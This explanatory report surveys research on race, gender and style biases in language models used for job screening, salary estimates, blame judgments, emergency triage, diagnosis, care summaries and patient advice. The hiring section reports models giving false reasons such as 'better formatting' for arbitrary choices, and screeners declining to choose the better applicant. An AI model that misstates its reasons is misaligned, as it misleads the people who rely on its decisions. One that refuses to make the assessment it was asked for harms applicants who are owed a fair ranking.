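Gao and colleagues modelled their test on the 2022 experiment. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. In a short prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager, look at one applicant and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

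The pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only one applicant, 953 times the one with the White-sounding name and 443 times the one with the Black-sounding name, give a gap of

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

The table gives the gaps for all fourteen models. A positive number means the model favoured White-sounding or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black-sounding or female names. An asterisk marks gaps that are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

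| Model | Applicants accepted (race test) | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40* | no result |
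| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that favoured White-sounding and male names. Every later model either showed no clear gap or leaned the other way. GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap on either trait.

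GPT-3.5's gap is about as large in percentage points as the one among human employers, but its relative effect on acceptance is much smaller. In the 2004 experiment, a White-sounding name made a callback about 50% more likely. With GPT-3.5, it made acceptance only about 2% more likely, because the model accepted 91% of all applicants. The bias is easier to see in the rejections. GPT-3.5 rejected roughly 10% of applicants with Black-sounding names and 8% of those with White-sounding names.

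The experiment used a single yes-or-no prompt, with reasoning turned off in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. An employer might well ask for a score or a written assessment, and might leave reasoning on. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a preference. If a name slightly lowers a model's assessment of an applicant, the answer changes only for borderline applicants, and a model that accepts nine applicants in ten has few of those.

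GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of applicants. Something other than the names probably changed between the tests, so the model's race and gender gaps may not be comparable.

### One applicant at a time, or two side by side

A test with a different design found the opposite bias in GPT-3.5. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each application included a résumé and a video interview transcript. The researchers changed the name, title and pronouns to suggest each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and asked models to rate every version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

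GPT-3.5 rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than White ones. Most of the other seven models favored the same groups, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. The pattern in GPT-3.5 persisted through several changes to the test, including rewording the prompt, removing the interviews and telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. It also persisted when the researchers replaced the district, which had diverse pupils, with a mostly White one in West Virginia to check whether the model was matching teachers to pupils.

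Gaebler and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024. If Gao and colleagues used an older version, OpenAI may have changed the model in between. But the task also changed, from a yes or no on a short profile to a rating of a long application. These two experiments don't show which difference matters more.

The choice of cut-off can affect which group appears to benefit, even with the same ratings. Gaebler and colleagues found that, among real applicants under their own identities, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to get a 5 but less likely to get at least a 4. At a cut-off of 3, the groups were about equal. These differences were too imprecise to prove much, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications.

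Asking a model to choose between two people tends to reveal preferences that separate ratings hide. Suppose a model favors one of two equally good applicants by a hundredth of a point because of their names. Rated separately on a five-point scale, both get a 4 and the difference disappears. If the model has to pick one, the favored applicant could win every time.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people. Being chosen brought a benefit in twelve scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a place at an elite university, and a loss in twelve others, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each person had a supporting document, such as an application letter or a manager's assessment. Rozado gave the models every pair of documents twice, swapping the genders the second time, so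 that neither gender had the better documents overall.

When the choice was favourable, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. Removing the line that stated each person's gender but keeping the names reduced this to 54.1%. The preference for women appeared in all twelve favourable scenarios except the two medical ones. When the choice was unfavourable, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. Most models showed no significant preference by ethnicity in either kind of scenario.

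The order of the documents mattered about as much as gender. In the favourable scenarios, the models picked the person listed first 57.2% of the time. An employer who shuffles the applicants will not favour any group this way, but the result for each applicant still depends partly on luck. Listing applicants by surname or application date gives the advantage to the same kinds of people every time.

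Rozado cites an earlier study in which models preferred women when they compared two résumés but rated men and women about equally when they saw one résumé at a time. A company that tests its software on single applicants can therefore miss bias that appears when it uses the software to rank them against each other. Separate ratings are not necessarily safe either, since Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in them.

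### Who gets the higher salary

Models that favour women for interviews may still estimate lower salaries for them. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

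The names were only part of the cause. The male résumés also used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the female ones used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate the two effects, the researchers took 300 résumés and combined male names, titles and pronouns with the female wording, and vice versa. They tested only four of the models this way because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in four of the eight, and accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gap in those four.

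For GPT-4o-mini, a male name had no significant effect on salary, and in Gao and colleagues' test the same model accepted women more often than men. Those results can both be true. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what someone earns, and men earn more on average, so a model may reproduce the existing pay gap without rating the woman's résumé lower. An employer who uses the estimate to make an offer would still pay her less. All five models are fairly old, so this year's models could give different results.

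### Averages that hide arbitrary decisions

A model with an average gap near zero, like GPT-5.4-mini, can still make many individual decisions that change with the name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of inconsistency in résumé summaries, which a model may write for a recruiter or another model.

Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared with eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job, and almost none mentioned the applicant's name or gender. On average, length and tone hardly varied with the name, and the factual sentences were mostly accurate for every group. But the fourth sentence occasionally changed a lot. In summaries of one résumé for a chief executive's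 job, Llama 3.1 8B wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's name. Only the second phrase describes something the applicant has done.

To find out whether such differences affect decisions, the researchers had two of the same four models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. If k of the eight versions reach the pass mark, the share of pairs of versions that get different decisions is

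k(8 − k) / 28,

because eight versions make 28 pairs. If six versions pass and two fail, for example, the name changes the decision in 6 × 2 / 28, or 43%, of the pairs.

When GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés directly, an average of 5.6% of decisions changed with the name at a pass mark of 6, and some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When it saw only the fourth sentence of each summary, the differences between groups disappeared, but the share of changed decisions rose to 8.8%. The second method would pass an audit that compared group averages, even though the name affected more decisions.

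With the whole four-sentence summary, the share was only 4.4%. A recruiter would normally see the whole summary, so the single-sentence result overstates the problem in ordinary use. But in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most, scores for the same résumé differed by two points or more 15% of the time, about twice as often as when the model read the résumé itself.

Much of this instability has little to do with names, because changing the name mostly affects decisions that were already unstable. Between 72% and 88% of the large differences between names occurred in cases that also varied more than usual when the researchers ran the same name twice. Nghiem and colleagues point out that employers can easily check for this by running the same application twice, and can send it to a person if the results differ.

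### Whether the model picks the better applicant

A model that ignores names may still be bad at judging applicants, so Castleman and colleagues measured criterion validity and discriminant validity. Criterion validity is the share of unequally qualified pairs in which the model picks the better applicant. Discriminant validity is the share of equally qualified pairs in which the model declines to choose.

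Both measures require pairs for which the right answer is known in advance. The researchers built these from 186 real job advertisements in four steps:

1. A language model splits the advertisement into required and preferred qualifications.
2. It writes a résumé for someone who has every required qualification and none of the preferred ones.
3. It makes a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and a stronger version by adding as many preferred ones.
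4. For the equal pairs, it rewords the original résumé without changing the qualifications. The researchers then add a name, or an award from a professional association, that suggests a race and gender.

An applicant who has all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more is the better choice, whatever weight an employer gives to each qualification. A test that compares such pairs therefore doesn't have to rely on past hiring decisions, which may have been biased or mistaken. It is also easier than real hiring, where applicants usually have different strengths, such as more experience or a better degree.

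The table shows how nine models did when they could pick either applicant or neither. The first two columns average the results for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Picks the better applicant, one qualification apart | Picks the better applicant, three apart | Declines to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.0% | 99.0% | 95% |
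| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 98.5% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 97.0% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.0% | 97.5% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69.5% | 93.0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 77.0% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 91.5% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.0% | 82.0% | 96% |

A screener can be even-handed and still poor, as Llama 3.3 70B was. It almost never chose arbitrarily between equal applicants, and in Gao and colleagues' test it had no significant racial gap. But when two applicants were one qualification apart, it found the better one less than half the time. Nearly all of its errors were refusals to choose. A model that always declined would score 100% on equal pairs and zero on unequal ones. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, nearly always chose someone, and about two-thirds of its errors on unequal pairs were choices of the worse applicant.

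The other seven models also made at least 84% of their errors by declining to choose. Declining does less damage than picking the wrong person if a recruiter then looks at the pair. If the software instead treats the two applicants as tied, the better one loses an advantage they had earned. When hundreds of people apply for one job, many will differ by about one qualification.

The models did worse on material closer to real life. Criterion validity fell by an average of 9 points on anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, from 94% to 87% for GPT-5 and from 72% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Models also gave false reasons for arbitrary choices, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formats. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones did best, so current models would probably score higher.

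*Fairness Is Not Enough* reports the same problem in eight widely used AI products. Several that looked fairly unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. If a product gives nearly everyone the same score, its group averages will match. Similarly, some voice models appeared unaffected by job candidates' accents because they gave almost everyone the same review.

Castleman and colleagues also found that when one applicant was better, the models overrated people of each race and gender about equally often. When the applicants were equal and the models had to choose, they chose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The preference for other groups shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. Race and gender therefore seem to have affected choices mainly when applicants were equal.

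The awards may explain part of the result for White men. The researchers filled in a template like "National Association of [group] Professionals". In the United States, such associations for Black professionals or for women are common and respectable, while many employers would find one for White men strange or offensive. A model that reacted to this would be responding to what the award suggests about the applicant as well as to the applicant's race. Results based on names alone avoid this problem.

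### Blame for the same misconduct

People also ask models to judge a person's behaviour, often their own. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the user describes doing something wrong and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, the user runs a small beekeeping business with a partner and has spent the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

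Ten models answered both versions. Gemini 3 Pro then counted the punitive and sympathetic words in each reply, rated the reply's severity, and judged whether it put all the blame on the user. In conflicts within couples, the average model put all the blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. Every model showed this gap, but its size varied widely.

| Model | All blame on a male user | All blame on a female user | Gap, in points |
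|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.2% | 70.2% | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 24.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 37.4 |

The scenarios about couples change both people's genders at once. The man writes about his girlfriend and the woman about her boyfriend, so a model might be harsher on the man because the user is male or because the victim is female. In the other scenarios, such as disputes at work, only the user's gender changes and the other person's is never stated. The average gap in full blame was about 6 points in those scenarios, and the severity of the replies hardly differed. The smaller gap may mean that the victim's gender matters a great deal, though the two sets also describe different kinds of conflict. Versions with same-sex couples would help to separate these explanations.

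The gap in full blame was smallest in the scenarios about minor violence, at 19 points, and largest in those about invasion of privacy, at 26. One could argue that some difference is justified because men are on average more dangerous to their partners, but that would better explain extra caution about violence than extra blame for misspent money.

The scoring seems sound enough to support the general result. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the judge, 97.5% of the gaps kept the same direction. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the user's gender agreed with the automatic scores about 80% of the time. Rozado found something similar with a different method. The only unfavourable scenario with a significant gender gap was a dispute between partners, in which the models more often found the man at fault.

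### Is overcorrection the cause?

Many researchers suspect that recent models favour women and minorities because developers trained them to avoid the older bias and went too far. This is usually called overcorrection, meaning a preference for a historically disadvantaged group when the candidates are equal. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the teaching study, but say that the cause is unclear.

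The timing is consistent with post-training as the cause. In Gao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points in 2023, disfavoured them by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. Developers deliberately work on bias during post-training, and OpenAI's own comparison showed that this stage greatly reduces gender stereotypes. A mild push in training would also be expected to produce a preference that works only as a tie-breaker, as in Castleman and colleagues' unequal and equal pairs.

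But the "before" in this account is a single model, and Gaebler and colleagues found that a version of it already favoured women and minorities. Gao and colleagues also argue that models with a larger racial gap tend to have a larger gender gap in the matching direction, which would suggest a common cause. Their figures give this weak support. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, and slightly below zero without GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no significant racial preference, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial preference and a modest preference for women.

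Other results are also hard to explain by a single correction. The models Rozado tested favoured women but showed almost no ethnic preference, although developers surely worry about racism as much as sexism. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, five leading models in a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Harsher judgments of men in quarrels may instead reflect the old stereotype that men are aggressors and women need understanding. Post-training could have several separate effects, and the text used in pretraining may also contribute.

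Researchers could test whether post-training causes the preference by giving a model the same résumés before and after it. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the researchers would have to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" rather than the written answers. If the preference appears only after post-training, they could repeat the training without the examples about discrimination and see whether the preference goes away. Si and colleagues compared the moral judgments of a small Qwen model before and after post-training. They report that the post-trained versions were often harsher on men than the base version was, and that reasoning did not reliably help. This supports the idea that post-training can create or enlarge such a gap, but the evidence comes from one small model and a different task.

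Outside the research papers, commentators tend to stress the results that match their existing concerns. *New Research* (2025), on the conservative website Legal Insurrection, presents the reversal as bias against White men and links it to chatbots' alleged left-leaning politics. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, published by the Brookings Institution, stress discrimination against Black men and call for more protection for applicants. The two articles are partly about different software, since Wilson and Caliskan simulated systems that search résumés for the closest matches to a job and did not ask a chatbot to decide.

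Researchers and commentators agree more about how to judge the reversal than these headlines suggest. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, warns readers not to mistake the reversal for a "fairness fix", and Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction unfair. Rozado recommends hiding race and gender from the model while still monitoring the results for each group.

People still disagree about whether unequal treatment can be fair when it offsets a disadvantage elsewhere. If human interviewers later favour White applicants by two points, a model that leans one point the other way might make the final result more equal. Anyone making this argument would need evidence that the two biases affect the same jobs and the same people. They would also be assuming that someone chose the size and direction of the preference. But an employer who switches from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama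 3.3 70B removes nearly all of a three-point racial gap without deciding anything about fairness.

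## Medical advice and clinical decisions

It is harder to tell who gains from a model's bias in medicine than in hiring, because extra tests and procedures can help a patient or expose them to cost and risk without benefit. A patient's sex or background can also justify a different decision. One patient may face several kinds of unevenness at once. A model may react to a label in the record or to the way the patient writes, and even a correct answer may not lead the patient to the right decision.

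### The same emergency with different labels

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether a patient's background changes models' medical recommendations, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from the researchers' own institution, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details identical. The models produced over 1.7 million recommendations on how urgently to treat the patient, which tests to run, what treatment to give and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

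The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further testing for those with low incomes. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that LGBTQIA+ patients were recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often, and that the patterns appeared in all nine models. A sevenfold difference could mean a rise from 1% of patients to 7% or from 10% to 70%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many people it would affect. Mount Sinai describes the changes in the models' decisions as occasional.

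*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that their biases varied by model and task. Qwen, for example, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

### When a difference is justified

A paired test shows that a label changed the recommendation but, as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) points out, not why the model responded to it. The test also doesn't show whether a good doctor would have responded to the label. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because they have nowhere to recover. It is much harder to defend advising a poor patient against further tests when a rich patient with the same symptoms gets a scan. If cost is a problem, the doctor can still recommend the scan and discuss how to pay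 for it.

A test that counts every difference in a model's answers as bias may overstate the problem, so researchers can ask clinicians which differences are acceptable. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) had three palliative care specialists assess GPT-4o's answers for bias.

Background can matter more in diagnosis, because some diseases are more common in some groups. Doctors combine this prior information with the patient's symptoms and test results:

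odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times as often it occurs in people with a disease as in people without it. Suppose a disease affects 3% of one group and 1% of another, and a patient has a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 10. The chance of disease rises to about 24% in the first group and 9% in the second, so it may be reasonable to test a patient from the first group sooner. If a scan finding then brings the combined likelihood ratio to 1,000, the chances rise to 97% and 91%, and the patient's group hardly matters.

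This reasoning goes wrong if a model exaggerates how much more common a disease is in one group. Docking, Li and colleagues asked two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to write 36,000 invented patient cases covering 18 conditions, then compared the patients' race and gender with US statistics (*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026). If 60% of the invented HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the model would overrepresent Black patients by 20 percentage points. The median overrepresentation across the 18 conditions was 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study of GPT-4 found 15 points.

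A model that writes one case at a time may describe the most typical patient each time. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, every invented patient could be a woman, even if the model represents that proportion correctly. Docking and colleagues consider this explanation and call for direct tests of whether the stereotypes affect clinical decisions. The harm is easier to see in medical teaching, where a student who learns from such cases may be slow to recognise lupus in a White man.

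### Smaller differences in newer models

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, studied triage, in which emergency staff decide who needs treatment first. US hospitals commonly use a scale from 1 (immediate life-saving care) to 5 (not urgent), and the scale's guidelines have no separate rules for race or sex. The researchers therefore assumed that neither should change the score, although they accept that sex can sometimes matter. They took real records of 205 emergency patients from a public dataset, varied each record across 12 combinations of race and sex, and had seven models score each version.

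Race made a significant difference in five of the seven models. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average score of 2.38 and White men 3.05, so it rated the same symptoms about two-thirds of a level more urgent in the women. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning shrank that gap to about 0.2. It also removed the significant race differences in two Claude models, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant differences, and neither did Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not reason by default.

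Lee and colleagues write that White men had the lowest priority in every model. Their averages show this for only three of the seven models, and in one of those three, White men tied with Asian men. The overall pattern is still the reverse of the usual disparities in human healthcare, and the researchers suggest that post-training may have caused it. If so, it would resemble the overcorrection that researchers suspect in hiring. Moving one patient up an emergency department queue makes another wait longer.

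Although o3-mini treated patients equally, it was not good at triage. In a separate test on hospital records, it rated 43% of patients as less urgent than the nurses had, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. The nurses may have made mistakes, but o3-mini also underrated urgency more often than GPT-4o on two other sets of cases, including one with scores that experts had checked.

Studies of more recent models have found small differences or none. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Diagnostic accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with basic prompts, but in none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy was about the same with both. The study reports that Black patients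 were disproportionately affected because accuracy was lower for them in four of the ten race comparisons. With four racial groups, chance alone would produce two or three such results on average, and four or more over a fifth of the time.

In a study of dental X-rays, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook 0.043 points better than men's on a five-point scale. The difference was statistically significant, but the study included 25,380 assessments, enough to detect differences that would almost never change a patient's treatment. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex on its recommendations.

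Reasoning reduced bias in triage and radiology, but the two reasoning models wrote more stereotyped cases than GPT-4. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A triage nurse's notes contain plenty of evidence about the patient, which reasoning may help a model focus on, whereas a request for an invented patient contains none. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote in its reasoning that a disease was "more prevalent in" a group before choosing the patient's race, but it didn't use any figures.

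### A consumer product that misses emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care, giving 960 responses in total.

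The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions but missed others, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the results were not precise enough to rule out differences that would matter to patients (TechBriefly, 2026). Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant effect of names on medical triage.

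The description of the symptoms mattered far more. When a case description played them down, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times higher, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). A 5% chance of such a shift, for instance, would rise to about 38%. A patient who plays down pain could therefore get worse advice than one who doesn't, even if neither patient's race or gender affects the product's answers. Patients who have learned that doctors don't take them seriously may be especially likely to play down their symptoms.

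Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* (2026) that clinicians are still better than LLMs at real-world triage.

### Typos, spaces and tone

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested whether the style of a patient's message affects the advice a language model gives. They used 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They made nine changes to each message, such as adding typos or extra spaces, putting everything in lower case, or making the tone more uncertain or more dramatic. They meant the changes to imitate how groups such as anxious patients, people with weak English and people who struggle with computers write.

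Four models answered each version three times: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Another copy of the smaller Llama recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource. Because models give varying answers even to identical messages, the researchers measured

effect = share of answers that change after the edit − share that change when the model answers the original again.

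If 10% of answers change when the question is simply repeated and 17% change after typos, the typos account for 7 percentage points. The table gives the effects on advice to manage at home, in percentage points. An asterisk marks an effect that was not significant.

| Change to the message | Advice changes in either direction | Patient newly told to manage at home | Newly told to manage at home, wrongly |
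|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0* | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The models' overall accuracy hardly changed, so an average score would not have shown the problem. The errors shifted towards too little care, which is usually more dangerous than too much.

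The changes also affected women more than men. Models were more likely to stop advising women to see a clinician, including women who needed to see one. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. When the researchers removed all mention of gender, gaps also appeared between patients the models inferred to be male and those they inferred to be female. Earlier research links uncertain and colourful language with female writers, so a model that responds to tone may treat women differently even when the text doesn't state their gender.

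The effects of adding spaces and removing capitals are more convincing than the effects of changing tone or gender. A simple program made the spacing and capitalization changes, so it could not alter any medical facts. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages to change their tone or gender, and it may have slightly altered the symptoms too. The dramatic versions were also about 10% to 15% longer than the originals. The researchers had clinicians' answers for only some of the cases, and they caution that a particular change will not always push advice in the same direction.

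In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 other cases, some through conversations with simulated patients. Every type of edit, from adding exclamation marks to changing the patient's gender, lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points. These effects are surprisingly similar for such different edits, so some other difference between the original and edited runs may have contributed.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may handle messy messages better. Still, the results fit the finding that clumsy English lowered the quality of replies to ordinary writing requests. A clinic that tests a model only on neat, complete messages will not learn how it responds to patients who write differently.

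### Flagging healthy people by their speech

A medical system can misinterpret speech even when it transcribes every word correctly. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) examines CognoMemory, an online tool that looks for signs of dementia in people's answers to 14 spoken prompts. The tool uses classifiers trained on speech and transcripts rather than a chatbot. The researchers recorded 1,395 people in the UK, including healthy speakers of Somali, Chinese and South Asian languages who also spoke English.

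The classifiers flagged 28% to 37% of healthy multilingual speakers as impaired, compared with 12% to 16% of healthy people who spoke only English. Speech recognition errors did not differ significantly between the groups, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. Long pauses and a narrow vocabulary can be early signs of dementia, but they are also common in people speaking a second language. All the training examples of dementia and milder impairment came from people who spoke only English, which gave the classifiers little chance to learn the difference.

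All the multilingual participants were healthy, so the study cannot show whether the tool also misses dementia in these groups. The false alarms alone could cause needless worry and fill memory clinics with healthy people. Black and South Asian patients are already underrepresented in the UK's memory services, and a tool that often misclassifies them could further discourage them from using those services.

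### What a summary leaves out

Models also affect care without giving any advice. Social workers and doctors increasingly use them to summarise long records, and a reader who trusts the summary may never see what it omitted. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries for gender bias using the records of 617 older people who received care from a London local authority.

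Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, made a male and a female version of each record and checked that they matched apart from gendered words. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Google's T5 and Meta's BART were from 2019, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 were from 2024. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. T5 and BART showed some, and Gemma showed the most.

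Gemma's summaries used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, a difference of about 5%. For mental health, the difference was about 8%. Gemma also described men's conditions more directly. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman as having "subsequent health complications". Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") instead of the person.

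The models left out details but rarely invented diagnoses. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the record. Gemma's summaries would therefore have scored well on a test that counted only false statements.

Even a 5% difference in word counts could matter, because local authorities allocate care according to need. If one summary mentions a broken neck bone and the other mentions only "healthcare needs", a manager may act faster on the first. Rickman did not test whether managers make different decisions, and the models were small versions that have since been replaced. The result for Llama 3 suggests that such bias is avoidable. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026) argues that choosing a model is therefore a clinical decision.

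### A model that knows the answer and a patient who does not get it

All these tests measure what a model writes. To find out what happens when people use a model, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

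Researchers at the University of Oxford randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use anything they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
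| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, which implies a success rate of a little under half. Participants who used a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

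On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Much of this drop came from missing information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and the participant added more later in only 7 of those. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient hasn't thought to mention, but these models often failed to ask.

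The second loss was larger, since fewer than half of the participants who were offered a relevant condition can have listed one, unless many others thought of one without help. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

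Some failures came from the models' own inconsistency. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A user who sees only one reply cannot know that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions relevant to a scenario while their users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Simulated patients probably describe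 their symptoms more completely and follow advice more readily.

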